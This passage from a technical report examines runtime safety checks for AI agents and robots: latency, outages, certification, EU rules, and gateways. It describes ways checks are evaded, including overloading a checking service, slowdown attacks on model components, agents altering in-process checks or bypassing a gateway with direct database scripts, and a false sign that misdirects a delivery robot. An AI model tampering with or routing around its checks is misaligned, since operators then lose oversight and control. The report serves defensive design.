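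Stopping can also prolong an error. If neither the arm nor the scene moves, the check may keep returning the same wrong verdict, much as the humanoid's filter did for 61 seconds. The robot then needs an operator or a separate recovery routine. Requiring three refusals in a row before braking would filter out isolated errors but few bursts of errors, and it would delay every justified stop by 40 ms.

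Clustering is more dangerous when a check misses a hazard. If a check missed a person in 10% of cycles, independently each time, it would miss the same person five times in a row in only one case in 100,000. But a check that fails to detect people in dark clothing could miss the same person in every cycle, however often it runs.

Adding a second copy of the same model may not help much. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the cases in which at least one failed. If the two fail equally often, the second fails in about 95% of the cases in which the first does. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced this overlap. The agents were doing tasks rather than checking actions, and the study did not compare successive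 moments. Still, it gives designers a reason to back up a model-based check with a different kind of test, such as a distance limit.

Errors cluster in enterprise software too. A fixed rule that wrongly blocks a query will block it again when the agent retries. The 500 harmless calls in the AEGIS test were database reads, file reads, requests to other programs and text processing. An agent whose job is to delete old records could be wrongly blocked much more often, so a company should test a check on its own agents' work.

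### Where the check runs and what happens when the link fails

Physical distance explains only part of a check's delay. The measurements below come from systems described in earlier sections.

| Where the check runs | Example | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's own process | Microsoft's rule engine | Median 0.0086 ms |
| Separate service on the same machine | AEGIS | Median 8.3 ms, 99th percentile 23.1 ms |
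| Local wired network | Franka arm, network round trip only | Average 0.24 ms, maximum 0.50 ms |
| Workstation reached over Wi-Fi | Ethical rules of De Sanctis and colleagues | Average 76.1 ms, maximum 104 ms |
| Remote service | Uchibeke's checking service | Median 53 ms, 99th percentile 76 ms |

The robot's network round trip is much shorter than a call to AEGIS on the same machine, because AEGIS also extracts text, scans it and exchanges web messages. Moving a check closer to the agent therefore helps only if the network is slowing it down. Running the check inside the agent's process is fastest, but an agent that can execute its own code there may be able to alter it. A separate process with its own permissions is harder to tamper with.

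A check that runs as a separate service can also become unreachable. If agents then refuse every action, a service with 99.9% availability will halt them for almost nine hours a year. If they carry on unchecked, an attacker can bypass the check just by overloading the service. A company can compromise by keeping a recent copy of the rules on each machine, using it to approve low-risk reads, and holding everything else until the connection returns.

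A robot that loses its connection to the remote service during a task should finish only what the service has already approved, and only until that approval expires, then switch to its verified fallback. Each verdict should identify the exact action it covers, so that a late approval can't release a different action.

An attacker can craft inputs that slow down a model-based component. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (Han, Wu and Chen, 2026) reports slowdowns of up to 6.96 times in tests. Any safety check that uses a model therefore needs a timeout and a safe default.

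A shorter timeout causes more false blocks, because safe actions are refused when their checks don't finish in time. If AEGIS timed out at its 99th percentile of 23.1 ms, about 1% of calls would time out, nearly doubling its 1.2% false-block rate. A software agent can avoid this by waiting a full second, but a robot can't wait longer than its control period or stopping distance allows, so its check has to be reliably fast.

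A safe default also gives an attacker a way to stop useful work. Chepuri and Srivastava warn that repeated false warnings could keep a robot standing still. The system should therefore alert a person after repeated refusals or timeouts.

### Why a language-model check is hard to certify

Safety standards for machines rate each safety function, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit, by its hourly probability of a dangerous failure, meaning one that prevents the function from working when someone needs it. Universal Robots lists a probability of less than 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ for each safety function of its arms, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per 600 years of continuous operation.

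Manufacturers establish such figures from the known failure rates of components, the use of duplicate circuits and self-tests, and strict procedures for developing the software. Demonstrating the same rate by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take almost 17 million hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots would need nearly two years, and a change to the software could invalidate the result.

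This method doesn't cover a language model's mistakes. The model can misjudge a scene while its hardware works perfectly, and engineers have no accepted way to convert such misjudgements into a probability per hour. RoboSafe, the most protective of the guardrails compared in the previous section, let 5.8% of harmful instructions lead to harm. As a rough estimate, if a robot received one such instruction every 1,000 hours, harm would follow about once every 17,000 hours.

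Connecting other equipment to a safety function also weakens its rating. Universal Robots requires designers to add the failure probabilities of all the parts. If a light curtain and its controller contribute 2 × 10⁻⁷, the total could reach 3.8 × 10⁻⁷. If one of the parts were a model with no established failure probability, the total could not be calculated.

Designers can avoid this by keeping the language model outside the certified function. The model may signal the robot to slow down or refuse a task, but it must not be able to cancel a protective stop or relax a certified limit. The safety case then doesn't depend on the model. Designers still have to allow for refusals that are themselves dangerous, as with the robot pouring hot liquid.

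### The law as of December 2026

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 set one general reliability level for safety-related control functions. The 2025 edition largely replaces this with separate requirements for each function, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company. The new edition doesn't apply to healthcare or service robots (EVS, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, 2025), so a care robot needs to follow other standards.

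The European Union listed the new edition in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026. Authorities presume that a robot built to a listed standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. However, this listing falls under the Machinery Directive of 2006, which the Machinery Regulation will replace on 20 January 2027. In April, the European Commission (2026) was still analysing which of the Directive's standards it could list again under the Regulation, so manufacturers can't assume that the September listing will carry over.

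In July, the European Union adopted Regulation 2026/1744, which moves the detailed requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission has to write these requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reported in August that no AI standards were listed yet under the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, manufacturers may use the standards listed under the AI Act, but the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements still apply from January.

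The amended AI Act treats a component as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. This definition clearly covers a model that detects people so that a robot can stop, but it often won't cover a check on whether the robot has permission to do a task.

Chepuri and Srivastava describe a delivery robot that reads a false sign and takes a parcel to the wrong room. The trip endangers nobody, but the user never authorised it. In 240 simulated attacks of this kind, two language models followed the false instruction 109 times, and AuthGuard-R, the researchers' permission check, rejected all 109 resulting actions. Because the robot's safety check is separate, a manufacturer could certify it without AuthGuard-R. Chepuri and Srivastava have not yet tested the system in a running ROS 2 or simulator loop,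 so its effect on a robot's timing is unknown.

### What companies need from a check

Companies that run software agents need to be able to reconstruct what an agent did and why the check allowed it, but they usually don't need a failure probability per hour. For each call, AEGIS records the tool's name, its full arguments and output, the time and the decision. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* proposes measuring audit completeness, the share of required fields that a record contains. If a rule requires eight fields and the log has six of them, completeness is 75%.

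Writing a complete record adds little delay to a tool call, but writing one for every joint command on a robot could take up much of the control period. Prifti and colleagues measured 127 microseconds per log entry, so 1,000 entries a second would use 12.7% of the time available. A robot can instead keep recent commands in memory and save them only when a check intervenes.

Companies use many agent frameworks, the software libraries that connect models to tools. A check built into one framework doesn't cover agents built with another. A gateway, a server that all tool calls pass through, can apply the same rules to every agent, but it adds another network connection.

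Even a gateway may let some calls through unchecked. *Preventing Cross-Domain Resource Abuse in MCP* (2026) describes a different system called AEGIS, which runs on a gateway and prepares a structured description of each tool in advance. It treats calls to tools with no stored description as outside its rules, so a newly added tool could escape those rules until the system has processed it. Holding such calls until a description is ready would be a safer default.

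Agents may also bypass the gateway, for example by running a script that connects directly to the database. If a check catches 95% of the violations it examines but only 80% of violations pass through it, it catches 76% overall. A faster check would still miss the other 24%. A company can close the direct route by giving the database password only to the gateway, then confirm that a script without the password can't connect.
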